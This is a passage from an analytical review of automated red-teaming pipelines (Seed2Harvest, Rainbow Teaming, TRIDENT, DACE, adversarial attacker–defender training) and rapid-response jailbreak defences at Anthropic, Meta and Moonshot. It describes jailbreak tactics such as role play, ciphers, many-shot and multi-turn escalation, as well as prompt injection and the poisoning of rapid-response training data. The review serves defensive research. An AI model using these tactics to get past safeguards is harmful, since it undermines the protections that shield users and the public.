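Earlier rounds helped a little, but most of the improvement on a threat came from its own round. The guard had already trained on thousands of examples of classical Chinese and role-play disguises when it was first tested on the mathematical one, and it still scored only 68.7. Two earlier tactics are too few to be conclusive, since the other rounds dealt with new subjects rather than new disguises. But the results suggest that training on variants of one tactic mostly protects against that tactic, and that someone still has to identify the next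 one.

The test prompts came from customer traffic and excluded the examples that had started each round. Ming and colleagues also reproduced published attacks that use the same three disguises, and the final guard scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on them. They did not train a guard on the 30 or more human examples alone, so their results do not show how much the expansion to 4,000 added.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the company's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the generators wrote poorly. After two failed rounds, the staff took over. Proliferation cannot produce useful variants of a tactic that the generator cannot imitate, however good the human examples are.

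Some systems with a similar name do not start from a human attack. OpenAI describes a "rapid response loop" for defending the agent in its Atlas browser against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. One update came after the company's automated red teaming found a new class of attacks. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

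### When a fast fix is enough

Peng and colleagues argue that Rapid Response can limit real misuse only if developers find new jailbreaks early and update their systems quickly, and if the harm requires more than one successful reply. A fix made the next day can interrupt an attacker who needs weeks of help, but it comes too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

Anthropic's safeguards report relies on this last condition. It assumes that a person with little expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak covering the whole subject to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The report acknowledges that the protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

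Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, although deployment could take days. For attacks that expose a more basic weakness, the company allows weeks or months to develop a different defense.

Early detection depends partly on whether people report what they find. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across its restricted weapons topics, and paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Reports can also be malicious. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can tamper with a rapid-response system's training data through the examples it receives. A model that screened those examples missed about 10% of the tampered ones. Sangfor keeps a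 human check at the start of each round partly for this reason.

A developer may have little time to respond to an attack, as a case from June 2026 shows. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the government acted when the company did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

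Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The model returned on July 1, about three weeks after the suspension. Anthropic does not say whether it used proliferation. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, not to new ones.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor, partly because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, while CNAS describes its severity as contested. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said it was creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It is also drafting a severity scale with other companies to decide how urgently to respond. The published draft allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a basic capability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

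## Seed2Harvest and the expansion of crowd-written image prompts

Rapid Response and Sangfor's system stay close to an attack that someone has already used. Seed2Harvest starts from a large collection of human attacks on text-to-image models and tries to make them more varied while keeping what made them work. It also compares generators given human prompts, descriptions of human tactics, or both, which the earlier projects did not do. The team used the prompts only to test models, not to train them, so the results show what the generators wrote but not whether training on it would make a model safer.

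### Harmless words and unsafe pictures

The human prompts come from a public contest described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers looked for prompts that seem harmless but lead a model to draw something violent, sexual, hateful or stereotyped. Some used a tactic, such as describing a red liquid instead of blood. Others found that an ordinary, undisguised sentence about a beach could produce nudity.

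A contributor typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models, without knowing which model made each one. If one of the pictures was harmful, the contributor could submit it with notes on how the prompt worked and what kind of harm the picture showed. In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. Five professional raters then checked each pair.

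Contributors reported using no concrete attack in half of the submissions. The organisers had wanted such cases, but they cannot serve as descriptions of tactics. The organisers also read the contributors' free-text notes and found two kinds of attack not listed on the form. One was wordplay, including negation and vague phrasing. The other exploited gaps in the models' knowledge of religion, culture and history.

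Website statistics suggest that about 58% of the contributors were in North America and almost none were in Africa. One enthusiast supplied 37% of the first round's submissions. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a second round that involved communities in Sub-Saharan Africa.

### From 1,000 prompts to 27,650

Quaye and several of the same colleagues then built Seed2Harvest to expand the collection. They chose 1,000 human-written prompts as seeds, balanced across sexual, violent, hateful and biased content. They used the contributors' annotations to draw up seven strategies: coded language, double meanings, negation, vagueness, visual similarity, changes of demographic group and changes of place.

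The pipeline applies all seven strategies to every seed. For each strategy, four generators (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) receive the seed, a description of the strategy and the type of harm the contributor reported. Each generator writes five variants and explains how each one uses the strategy, which gives 20 candidates per strategy. The pipeline then groups the candidates by embedding similarity and keeps four that differ from one another.

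Applying seven strategies to 1,000 seeds, with four variants for each combination, would give 28,000 prompts if none were lost. The team ended up with about 27,650. The generators often refused, so the team rewrote its instructions several times, but all four generators still refused occasionally. Refusals are most likely for the most sensitive material, so the expanded set probably underrepresents variants of the most explicit human prompts. The number of finished prompts would not reveal this, because the pipeline keeps only four of every 20 candidates and can lose several to refusals and still have four left.

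Choosing variants by their embeddings may favour superficial changes, such as a new setting or cast of characters, over new tactics.

### Seeds, strategies or both

The team compared the human prompts with three generated sets. The generators worked from seeds without strategies for the first, from strategies without seeds for the second, and from both for the third, which is the full method. Three automatic classifiers judged the resulting pictures. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. The Stable Diffusion filter flags pictures whose embeddings are close to any of 17 sexual concepts. Q16 judges more broadly whether a picture is inappropriate, including for violence or hate. The attack success rate here is the share of pictures that a classifier flagged:

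| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Seed only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Strategy only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Seed and strategy | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

The team describes the full method's success as comparable to that of the human prompts. Their average rates over the three classifiers are close, at 25.0% for the human prompts and 26.3% for the full method. But relative to the human prompts, the full method's rate fell by a quarter on NudeNet and by more than a third on Q16, while it more than doubled on the Stable Diffusion filter.

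*Lexically-Constrained Automated Prompt Augmentation* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier version of the method, with only two strategies, kept about 72% of the human prompts' failure rate. The full method kept a similar share, 75% on NudeNet and 63% on Q16. Some drop in failure rate is to be expected even from good variants, because contributors submitted a prompt only after seeing it produce a harmful picture, whereas the pipeline included its variants without testing them.

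The rise on the Stable Diffusion filter is hard to interpret because the paper's breakdown by image model doesn't fit the overall figures. On this filter, the breakdown gives rates of 2.6%, 8.9% and 8.0% for the full method. It omits two other models because their results were nearly identical to those of models it includes, so no average across the models could reach the overall 36.3%. The breakdown also conflicts with the overall figures for the other two classifiers, with 38% to 51% on NudeNet and 14% to 19% on Q16. If the breakdown is right, the full method roughly matched the human prompts on those two classifiers and did worse on the Stable Diffusion filter, which is the reverse of the main result.

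The filter looks only for sexual concepts, but it flagged 41% of the pictures from prompts about bias and 40% of those from prompts about sexual content. Either the prompts about bias often produced nudity, or the filter was often mistaken. Either way, a flag is weak evidence of whether the picture contained the stereotype that the human seed had exposed.

Human raters would be a better check. In the contest, Quaye and colleagues found that a larger set of commercial classifiers missed harm in about 10% of the submitted pictures, and advised developers to have people judge at least some of the results. However, people also disagree about bias. Contributors marked 407 submissions as showing stereotypes, but a majority of the five raters saw a stereotype in only three of them.

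None of these rates measures whether the prompts still look harmless. The contest gave points only when raters considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. A generated variant that simply asks for nudity would count as a success under the classifiers, even though it had lost the harmless appearance that made the human prompts valuable.

The comparison still offers some evidence about what each kind of seed contributes. On NudeNet and Q16, the variants made from human prompts alone came closest to the success rates of the human prompts. They may have kept whatever made the original prompts work, which contributors often could not explain. They may also have succeeded just by keeping the subject, since a scene that tends to produce nudity will probably do so again after light rewording.

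Generators given only strategies produced the highest rate on NudeNet and the lowest on the Stable Diffusion filter. The team concludes that strategies alone produce a narrow set of attacks, and that combining them with seeds balances exploration with the use of prompts that have already worked. The results by image model support part of this conclusion, because the full method beat the strategy-only prompts on Q16 and the Stable Diffusion filter for every model listed.

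But the strategy-only generators also ran under different conditions. Their instructions mentioned a desired type of harm without specifying one, whereas the generators with seeds received the type that the contributor had reported. That omission could explain a drift towards sexual content. The team also asked for 1,000 prompts per strategy at once, rather than five at a time as in the full method, and a model writing such a long list may start to repeat itself. Because of refusals, they obtained only 150 per strategy, or 1,050 in all.

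The strategy-only set also drew on human examples, because several of the strategy descriptions included sample prompts or substitutions. Such examples may matter, since Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions for an attacking model across 22,500 attacks on language models and found higher success rates when the instructions contained examples.

### What the place names measure

The team's main evidence for greater diversity is geographic. They used a language-processing program to extract place names from the prompts, along with the names of nationalities and of religious and political groups. They then counted the different names and calculated their Shannon entropy, as a measure of how varied they were:

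| Prompts | Different locations | Entropy (bits) | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58 | 5.28 | 90% |
| Seed only | 186 | 6.34 | 84% |
| Strategy only | 130 | 5.99 | 85% |
| Seed and strategy | 535 | 7.48 | 83% |

The last column divides each entropy by log₂ n, the highest value possible with n locations. The full method's locations were slightly less evenly spread than those in the human prompts, so the higher entropy came entirely from the larger number of names. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to 2^H equally common locations, so the gain is still substantial, from about 39 for the human prompts to about 179 for the full method.

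However, the instructions made much of this increase inevitable. Under the changes-of-place strategy, the generator must replace every location in the seed with others from different continents, and add one if the seed has none. This strategy produced about 4,000 of the finished prompts. For example, one human seed described two people wrestling and named no location. Its four variants under this strategy contain 12 different places and nationalities but still describe people wrestling. The strategy that changes demographic groups can add more names, since the extraction program also picks up nationalities and religions.

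Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage in red teaming "a design decision rather than a discovery", and the same applies to place names. A longer list of countries shows that the generator followed its instructions, not that it found new weaknesses related to those countries.

The sets also differ greatly in size, and a larger set has more chances to include a rare name. The full method produced about 28 times as many prompts as it started with. The fairest comparison in the table is between the human set, with 58 locations in 1,000 prompts, and the strategy-only set, with 130 in 1,050. This increase is much smaller than the full method's increase to 535, and the generators produced it without seeing any of the seeds. Most of the 130 names may come from the 150 prompts written under the changes-of-place strategy.

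Instructions and strategies do not fully explain the increase, though. The seed-only set reached 186 locations even though no strategy called for them. The generators were told to write diverse, creative and novel prompts, and they apparently added places without being told to. Each generator was also told to write three variants per seed, so this set was probably several times larger than the human one.

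Even a fair count of locations would not measure attack tactics. Suppose someone copies a single prompt 1,000 times and inserts a different town in each copy. The entropy of the towns is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is well above the full method's 7.48, but the entropy of the tactics is zero because every copy uses the same one.

Varying the location can still be useful for testing. An image model may draw a wedding in one country respectfully and the same wedding elsewhere as a caricature, and a test limited to 58 locations could easily miss this. In one of the team's examples, the model failed on a variant that differed from the human seed mainly in the nationalities it named. Prompts like these can help developers find where a known weakness appears.

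Attacks that depend on local knowledge are harder to obtain by substitution. A generator that replaces one country with another may keep a symbol that has no special meaning in the new setting and miss one that would be offensive there. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), who include several of the Seed2Harvest researchers, found attack patterns that rely on local culture and language, and clusters of prompts around regional themes such as religion in India. Some of the harms they identified, such as pictures that violate a religious norm or ignore a local custom, fall outside existing safety categories. They argue for collecting data with local participants instead of relying on scale alone.

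Seed2Harvest acknowledges that a narrow set of seeds can lead the generators to repeat or amplify existing biases instead of finding new weaknesses, and that variants may rely on stereotypes because the generators learned mostly from English text. The concentration of contributors makes the first problem more serious, because if many of the seeds came from one prolific person, the pipeline would reproduce that person's habits across many variants.

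A newer paper by the team, *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to two more collections of prompts. The team reports that the generated prompts were again about as successful as the human ones, while geographic and demographic coverage grew about 20-fold on average. They base the strategies on an analysis of 3,748 human prompts and describe the method as a way to amplify human testers, not replace them. The larger coverage figure measures the same kind of diversity as before, so it does not show how many human tactics survived.

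### Comparing tactics in sets of equal size

To find out whether Seed2Harvest increased the variety of attacks, researchers would have to count tactics in equally large samples. Size matters for tactics as much as for place names. If a share pᵢ of the prompts in a set uses tactic i, the expected number of different tactics in a random sample of n prompts is

E = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A tactic that appears in one of every 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of turning up in a sample of 1,000, but is almost certain to turn up in a sample of 27,650. A raw count of tactics would therefore be higher for the expanded set even if its tactics were no more varied.

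The researchers could draw 1,000 prompts from each of the four sets, replace all locations and demographic terms with neutral placeholders, and mix the prompts. Readers who did not know each prompt's source would then describe how it works. They should use their own words instead of choosing among the seven strategies, because the full method applies every strategy to every seed. Labels taken from the instructions would therefore be spread almost evenly, with an entropy close to log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, whatever the generators had written.

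The readers would also have to record prompts that produce harmful images for no apparent reason, since contributors put half of their submissions in that category. Generating the images would require the original wording of the prompts, including any locations, and people would have to judge at least some of the images.

If the seed-based sets contained many human tactics missing from the strategy-only set, the human prompts would be passing on more than the descriptions do. If the full method and the strategy-only set contained mostly the same tactics, the seeds would mainly be supplying subjects. Tactics found only in the generated sets would be the best evidence that expansion adds something new, although they might come from the generators' training data.

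Seed2Harvest withholds its generated prompts to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot label them. But the contest data and the instructions for the generators are public, so anyone could repeat the expansion fairly quickly. Labeling the new prompts would take longer, about 330 hours for one pass through all 4,000 at the contest raters' pace of about five minutes each.

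## Pipelines that take only categories or lessons from humans

Quaye and colleagues gave one set of generators only descriptions of strategies, and these generators still wrote prompts that led to harmful pictures. Several pipelines for language models are designed so that people supply only a list of categories or a few general lessons, and models write every attack. If the output contains a tactic that is missing from the list or the lessons, the generator either invented it or took it from its training data.

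*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses models to fill a grid of categories with attacks. *TRIDENT* combines categories of harm with published attack methods. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) and *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both train an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

| Pipeline | What people supplied | What models supplied |
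|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Ten kinds of harm, ten attack styles and some handmade examples of each style | The harmful requests and the attacks |
| *TRIDENT* | 14 kinds of harm and six published attack methods | Scenarios, characters, requests and disguised versions |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | Ten research papers on jailbreaks, and 4,000 harmful requests from a public dataset | Summaries of the papers, further strategies and the attacks |
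| DACE | 12 kinds of harm and Rainbow Teaming's ten styles | Practice examples for the attacker and the attacks |

### Filling a grid

Rainbow Teaming adapts a method from evolutionary computing that keeps the best solution found so far for each combination of features. The features are the kind of harm, such as fraud, and the attack style. The ten styles are slang, technical terms, misspellings, wordplay, uncommon dialects, role play, false authority, emotional manipulation, hypothetical questions and historical settings. There are also ten kinds of harm, so Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt for each of 100 combinations.

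A model first writes prompts for each kind of harm and rewrites them in different styles, so the search needs no seed dataset. The search then repeats these steps about 2,000 times. It picks an existing prompt at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The generator, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt for the new kind of harm and then for the new style. If the wording is too close to the original, the search discards the result. Otherwise the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer stays in the cell.

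Suppose the library's grid has one row for endings and another for murderers' names, with columns for role play and technical terms. The search might turn a role-play prompt about an ending into a question about a murderer's name phrased in technical terms. If the new prompt gets the chatbot to reveal more than the current prompt in the matching cell did, it replaces that prompt.

Samvelyan and colleagues found more successful attacks when they borrowed prompts from other cells than when they wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. With the full method, about 92% of the final prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against two less protected models.

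A full grid can still contain very similar attacks. When the researchers removed the check on wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 (1 means complete overlap), because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. The style labels are only instructions to the generator, and no classifier checks whether a finished prompt follows them. One of the two classifiers that measure success does check the kind of harm, counting an attack only if the answer is harmful in the way its cell specifies.

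Filling every cell also does not make the attacks strong. The prompts developed against Llama 2 7B worked on that model 95% of the time, while those developed against Mistral 7B covered the same 100 cells but worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time.

### Searching the same grid again

To test the prompts as training data, Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,500 prompts by running 15 searches against Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of these, paired with refusals from a larger version of Llama 2, and kept 300 for testing. The attack success rate on the 300 fell from 92% to 0.3% (about one prompt) when GPT-4 judged the answers, and from 95% to 0.7% (about two prompts) when Llama Guard did.

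They then ran the search again on the trained model, and 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. The new search used the same kinds of harm, styles and generator as before, but it could adapt to the trained model, whereas the 300 test prompts had been written against the old one. The first search had reached 92%, so training had made the model considerably harder to attack, but the held-out test prompts missed most of the weaknesses that remained, even within the grid. The researchers expected further rounds of searching and training to help, but left them for later work.

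They also tested the model with PAIR, the automated attack that Jiang and colleagues compared with WildTeaming. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero. This is modest evidence of wider protection, because PAIR was already weak against this model. Llama 2 70B, which wrote the training prompts, also seems to have written the PAIR attacks, so the tested model may have learned to recognise Llama's style.

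Scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. But the training data contained no harmless prompts, and the evaluation did not measure refusals of harmless prompts that look like attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Meta has used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

### Varying the wording, the intent and the tactic

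Rainbow Teaming varies the harm and the style together, so its results don't show which kind of variety matters. *TRIDENT* separates variety in the wording of a request, the harm it aims at and the tactic that disguises it.

The pipeline uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama without safety restrictions. For each of the 14 kinds of harm, this model writes scenarios and invents characters for them, with jobs, personalities and life experiences. It then invents people those characters might know, which is meant to lead to harms outside the original 14. Finally, it writes harmful requests in each character's voice. Because a politician and a computer criminal use different vocabulary, the requests vary in wording as well as subject.

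This produces 26,311 direct requests. For a second dataset, the pipeline disguises the requests with six published methods, which use ciphers, computer code, less common languages, the past tense, personas and a mixture of rewriting techniques. It picks one disguised version of each request at random and keeps only those that get past Llama 3.1 8B. This leaves 18,773 adversarial prompts, each with a safe response from GPT-4o mini.

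To measure the value of each kind of variety, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that differed mainly in one of them. To reduce variety in wording, they rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary for one dataset and selected similar requests for another. For tactics, they disguised the same requests with only the past tense or only the mixture of rewriting techniques. The table shows attack success rates averaged over seven tests, with a different set of tests for each row.

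| Kind of variety | No safety training | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 27% | 19% for both versions | 12% |
| Tactic | 37% | 24% for past tense, 20% for mixed rewriting | 10% |

For intent, they compared training on two kinds of harm with training on all 14. The model trained on two did slightly better on those two and worse on the other 12.

The result for wording is hard to interpret because requests that resemble each other probably also share subjects, so selecting them may have reduced the variety of intents too. Rewriting the requests kept their subjects, but it may have made some less harmful or less clear.

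The comparison of tactics favours the varied dataset, because two of the seven tests used disguises from its six methods. Its largest advantage was on requests disguised with personas, which succeeded 9% of the time against the model trained on varied data, and 49% and 36% of the time against the two single-method models, which had not trained on personas. Without these two tests, the average success rates are 12% for the varied data and 21% and 17% for the single methods. On "Do Anything Now", the collection of human-written jailbreaks that Jiang and colleagues also used, the rates were 20% for the varied data and 30% and 26% for the others. Variety among known methods therefore gave some extra protection against human-written jailbreaks, but much less than it gave in the persona test.

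The characters broadened the range of harms. GPT-4o mini sorted the direct requests into 100 categories, and the entropy of their distribution was 6.21 bits, equivalent to about 74 equally common categories. The highest entropy among six other datasets was 5.56 bits, or about 47 categories.

There is no similar evidence for new tactics. Every disguise comes from one of the six methods, all of which researchers had already published, so people had done much of the inventive work before the pipeline started. *TRIDENT* measures the spread of tactics with Jiang and colleagues' classification method and reports how often ten common tactics occur. It finds a range comparable to that of WildTeaming's data, but this count would not reveal an unfamiliar tactic. The paper acknowledges that its dataset may not cover newer methods and suggests adding them to the pipeline as researchers develop them.

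### An attacker that starts from ten papers

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read ten papers about jailbreaks, along with any published code, and write down each paper's general strategy, main findings and advice on applying the strategy. Their attacker, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, started with these lessons rather than a fixed list. The defender was a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks.

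In each round, the attacker tried to get harmful answers to the 4,000 requests. When an attempt failed, it reviewed what went wrong and revised its strategy or proposed a different one. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successful attacks, then trained the defender to refuse those attacks while still answering 20,000 ordinary prompts. They restarted from the original defender each round and reused the accumulated attacks so that the defender would be less likely to forget earlier ones.

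They ran two rounds. To measure progress, they gave the attacker 100 new requests with eight attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked:

| Attacker | Defender | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Original | 55% |
| After round one | Original | 73% |
| After round one | After round one | 4% |
| After round two | After round one | 9% |
| After round two | After round two | 7% |

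These attacks come from the same attacker whose successful attacks made up the defender's training data, so they resemble held-out prompts from a single generator. Wang and colleagues call them unseen because the prompts are new. The final drop from 9% to 7% amounts to two requests and could easily be chance.

Five automated attacks from outside the ten papers provide a better test. Their average success rate was 20.75% against the original defender, 19.45% after the first round and 7.85% after the second. One attack accounts for nearly all of these successes, since three of the others never worked and the fourth succeeded less than 4% of the time. That attack succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender. It still succeeded 96% of the time after the first round, when the defender had become almost immune to its own opponent, and 38% after the second.

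The second round seems to have helped much more against that attack, although the figures come from a rule-based judge and depend on how success is defined. According to a model that also judged the answers, the original defender already resisted most of the attempts.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker on another hardened version of Llama 3 that was not part of the contest. Its success rate against this model rose from 39% to 57% after the first round and to 60% after the second. The low rates in the contest therefore come largely from the defender learning to resist this particular attacker, not from the attacker getting weaker. The small gain in the second round also suggests that the attacker learned little from it that was useful against other models.

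The researchers sorted the successful strategies into categories to look for new tactics. In the first round, fiction and role play were the most common, at about 25%, followed by technical and academic framing at about 20%. In the second round, fiction and role play fell below 5%, while abstract technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions rose to 24% and 22%.

The attacker clearly changed its approach after the defender adapted, but these categories were not new, since role play, technical terms and hypothetical questions are all on Rainbow Teaming's list. Counting strategy names is also a poor way to count tactics, because some names include a particular crime, so the same tactic can appear under several names.

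The most promising example is a strategy that resembles published multi-turn attacks not covered in the ten papers. But those attacks were public in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, so the attacker may have learned about them during its original training.

An ordinary 7-billion-parameter attacker model succeeded on only 8% of requests after the first round, whereas a reasoning model of the same size reached 52%. The lessons evidently did little for a model that could not build on them. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker without the lessons, so it is unclear how much the papers contributed.

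### Rewarding the attacker for variety

An attacker rewarded only for success has little incentive to explore. Tava found that such an attacker's prompts became more alike, and Yu and colleagues show that this can also make it weaker. They tested an attacker from MAGIC, an earlier two-model contest developed by some of the same researchers. Before any training, the attacker succeeded 33% of the time against four models from outside the contest. After 300 training steps, it succeeded 14% of the time, while DACE's attacker reached 68%.

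DACE rewards the attacker for using neglected combinations of harm and style. The 12 kinds of harm and ten styles form a grid of 120 cells, and the attacker has to name a cell with every prompt. An archive stores successful attacks. The bonus depends on how much a new prompt x would increase the entropy H of the archive's spread over the grid:

bonus(x) = max(0, (H with x − H without x) / largest increase that any cell could give)

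Without the division, the bonus would shrink towards zero during training, because one prompt changes the entropy of a large archive very little. Suppose the library's archive holds six attacks with false pretexts, three with stories and one with wordplay. Another wordplay attack would raise the entropy by 0.140 bits, the largest possible increase, and receive a bonus of 1. Another story would raise it by 0.027 bits and receive about 0.19. Another pretext would lower the entropy and receive no bonus. DACE halves the bonus if the attack fails.

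The defender also practises on earlier attacks. The system estimates how likely each archived attack is to work now, and selects those that seem dangerous or that it has rarely tested. Some of the attacker's prompts are harmless but designed to provoke a refusal, and the defender earns a reward for answering them.

With the bonus, the archive included attacks in every cell by the end of training, compared with 34.7% of cells without it. Adding the list to MAGIC without a bonus only lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's test attacks from 19.8% to 19.3%, whereas the full system lowered it to 6.8%.

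Coverage can exaggerate variety, because a single attack is enough to fill a cell. In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks occupied 88% of the cells and MAGIC's occupied 46%. But DACE's attacks were still concentrated in a few dozen cells, so the two had almost the same entropy, equivalent to about 32 equally used cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. The pool of attacks the defender practiced on was more even, equivalent to about 74 cells.

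The labels appear reliable. A separate classifier checked 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training, and its labels matched the attacker's for both harm and style at least 94% of the time. Rainbow Teaming had no comparable check on its styles.

The evidence that the bonus makes the defender safer is weaker. The 6.8% comes from Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the rewards during training. The rate is 25.7% with either of two independent judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o. MAGIC's rate with GPT-4o is almost the same, at 26.2%. On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, also judged by GPT-4o, the success rates are 8.0% for DACE and 8.3% for MAGIC, a difference of one prompt in 300.

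Yu and colleagues acknowledge that independent judges did not reproduce the very low rates, but argue that DACE kept its advantage over MAGIC under those judges. DACE did better in 22 of 24 comparisons, sometimes by a large margin. For example, MAGIC's rate on the WildJailbreak test was 46.7% when judged by WildGuard. But the experiments that removed one component at a time used only the training judge and one run each, so they are limited evidence that the bonus caused the improvement.

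The grid describes single prompts, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over several messages. Some of the protection still carried over to these attacks. When an automated attacker tried ten multi-message strategies for each request, at least one succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original model, 85.4% against MAGIC and 79.1% against DACE.

### Can a fixed list lead to new tactics?

A fixed list is an easy way to spread attacks over known types, as long as the pipeline checks the labels and discourages near copies. Chat logs don't provide this spread because a few tactics dominate them. But a fixed list's coverage depends on which types people include. For example, none of the ten styles that Rainbow Teaming and DACE share covers ciphers, which most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used.

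The attacker can still discover tactics outside the list. Yu and colleagues point out that their attacker can write anything, and that a successful prompt with an unlisted tactic still enters the archive and helps to train the defender. However, the attacker loses reward if it names a style outside the ten, so it has to label a new tactic as one of the listed styles. It earns no extra reward for the discovery, and a researcher reading the labels would not notice it. In Rainbow Teaming, a prompt with an unlisted tactic can also take a cell in the archive, but each later rewrite steers it back towards a listed style.

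Samvelyan and colleagues regard their fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that future systems could discover categories automatically. DACE's bonus should make it easier to add a type that people have found, because the attacker would quickly explore an empty cell, which earns the highest reward. Yu and colleagues have not tested this.

Training two models against each other pushes the attacker to try different tactics as the defender learns to resist the ones already used. Wang and colleagues' attacker did change its approach. But an attacker can succeed by switching to another familiar tactic, so this training does not require it to invent new ones. Even a system that searches specifically for new strategies may find them slowly. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, that found 73 in 23,000 attempts, or about one in every 315. Strategies that are new to the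 system may also already be known to people.

Researchers could test whether an attacker model had discovered a tactic by running the model with and without the human lessons. Blinded readers would describe the successful prompts, and the researchers would compare those descriptions with jailbreaks that were public before the model's original training data ended. A tactic with no earlier counterpart would be good evidence of discovery, and if it appeared only in the version with lessons, the human material probably helped. None of the four projects made this comparison, so the strategies that looked new may have come from the models' original training data.

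## Seeded data in Llama 3, Kimi K2 and Constitutional Classifiers

Companies that train widely used models combine several of the methods described so far and often publish only a paragraph or two about each method. Anthropic has published much more about its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guard classifiers trained on synthetic data. It also paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking them.

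### Llama 3 and Kimi K2

Meta got most of the safety training data for Llama 3 (2024) from vendors whose staff wrote it by hand. This data contained errors and inconsistencies, particularly where Meta's policies were subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check it. Meta also had models write additional adversarial prompts. Some came from Rainbow Teaming and some from a model prompted with examples and detailed instructions. Meta made others by mutating seed prompts to follow new types of attack.

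The new types of attack probably came in part from Meta's own red team, whose findings Meta used in its safety data. These experts tried published and unpublished techniques. Those that worked included hypothetical scenarios, personas, requests for disclaimers and gradual escalation. Several attacks kept working on successive versions of the model, especially when combined.

In many-shot jailbreaking, a published tactic, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request. Meta trained Llama 3 on conversations that contained such examples but ended with a safe reply. This largely neutralised the tactic, even with 256 examples in the prompt, and had little or no effect on harmless requests. Training and testing used the same tactic, so the result fits the pattern in Sangfor's data, where most of the protection against a threat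 came from training on that threat.

Meta does not report comparing Llama 3 with a version trained without the mutated seeds. Its experiments on safety data concerned the mixture as a whole. Meta concluded from them that quality matters more than quantity, and that smaller models need a larger proportion of safety data than bigger ones.

The Chinese company Moonshot describes a similar process in *Kimi K2* (2025). People first wrote seed prompts covering common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model then rewrote the prompts over several rounds to imitate jailbreaks that use role play, literary narratives or academic discussion. A target model answered them, and a judge model marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

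In this account, the human seeds mainly supply the subjects. The disguises seem to come from the attack model, perhaps following instructions that name the tactics. If so, the seeds could be useful for choosing which harms to cover without contributing any attack tactics.

Moonshot tested the finished model with an automated tool that generated three prompts for each combination of harm and attack type, or six where it could write in both English and Chinese. People reviewed the results. The table shows how often Kimi K2 passed in two of the five groups of harms:

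| Type of attack | Harmful content | Criminal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 98% | 100% |
| Encoded text | 100% | 97% |
| Injected instructions | 93% | 76% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model | 92% | 58% |
| Escalation over several messages | 65% | 56% |

Kimi K2 resisted direct requests almost perfectly but did much worse in escalating conversations. There is no version of the model trained without the seeds, or with a different attack model, to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the training prompts caused this difference.

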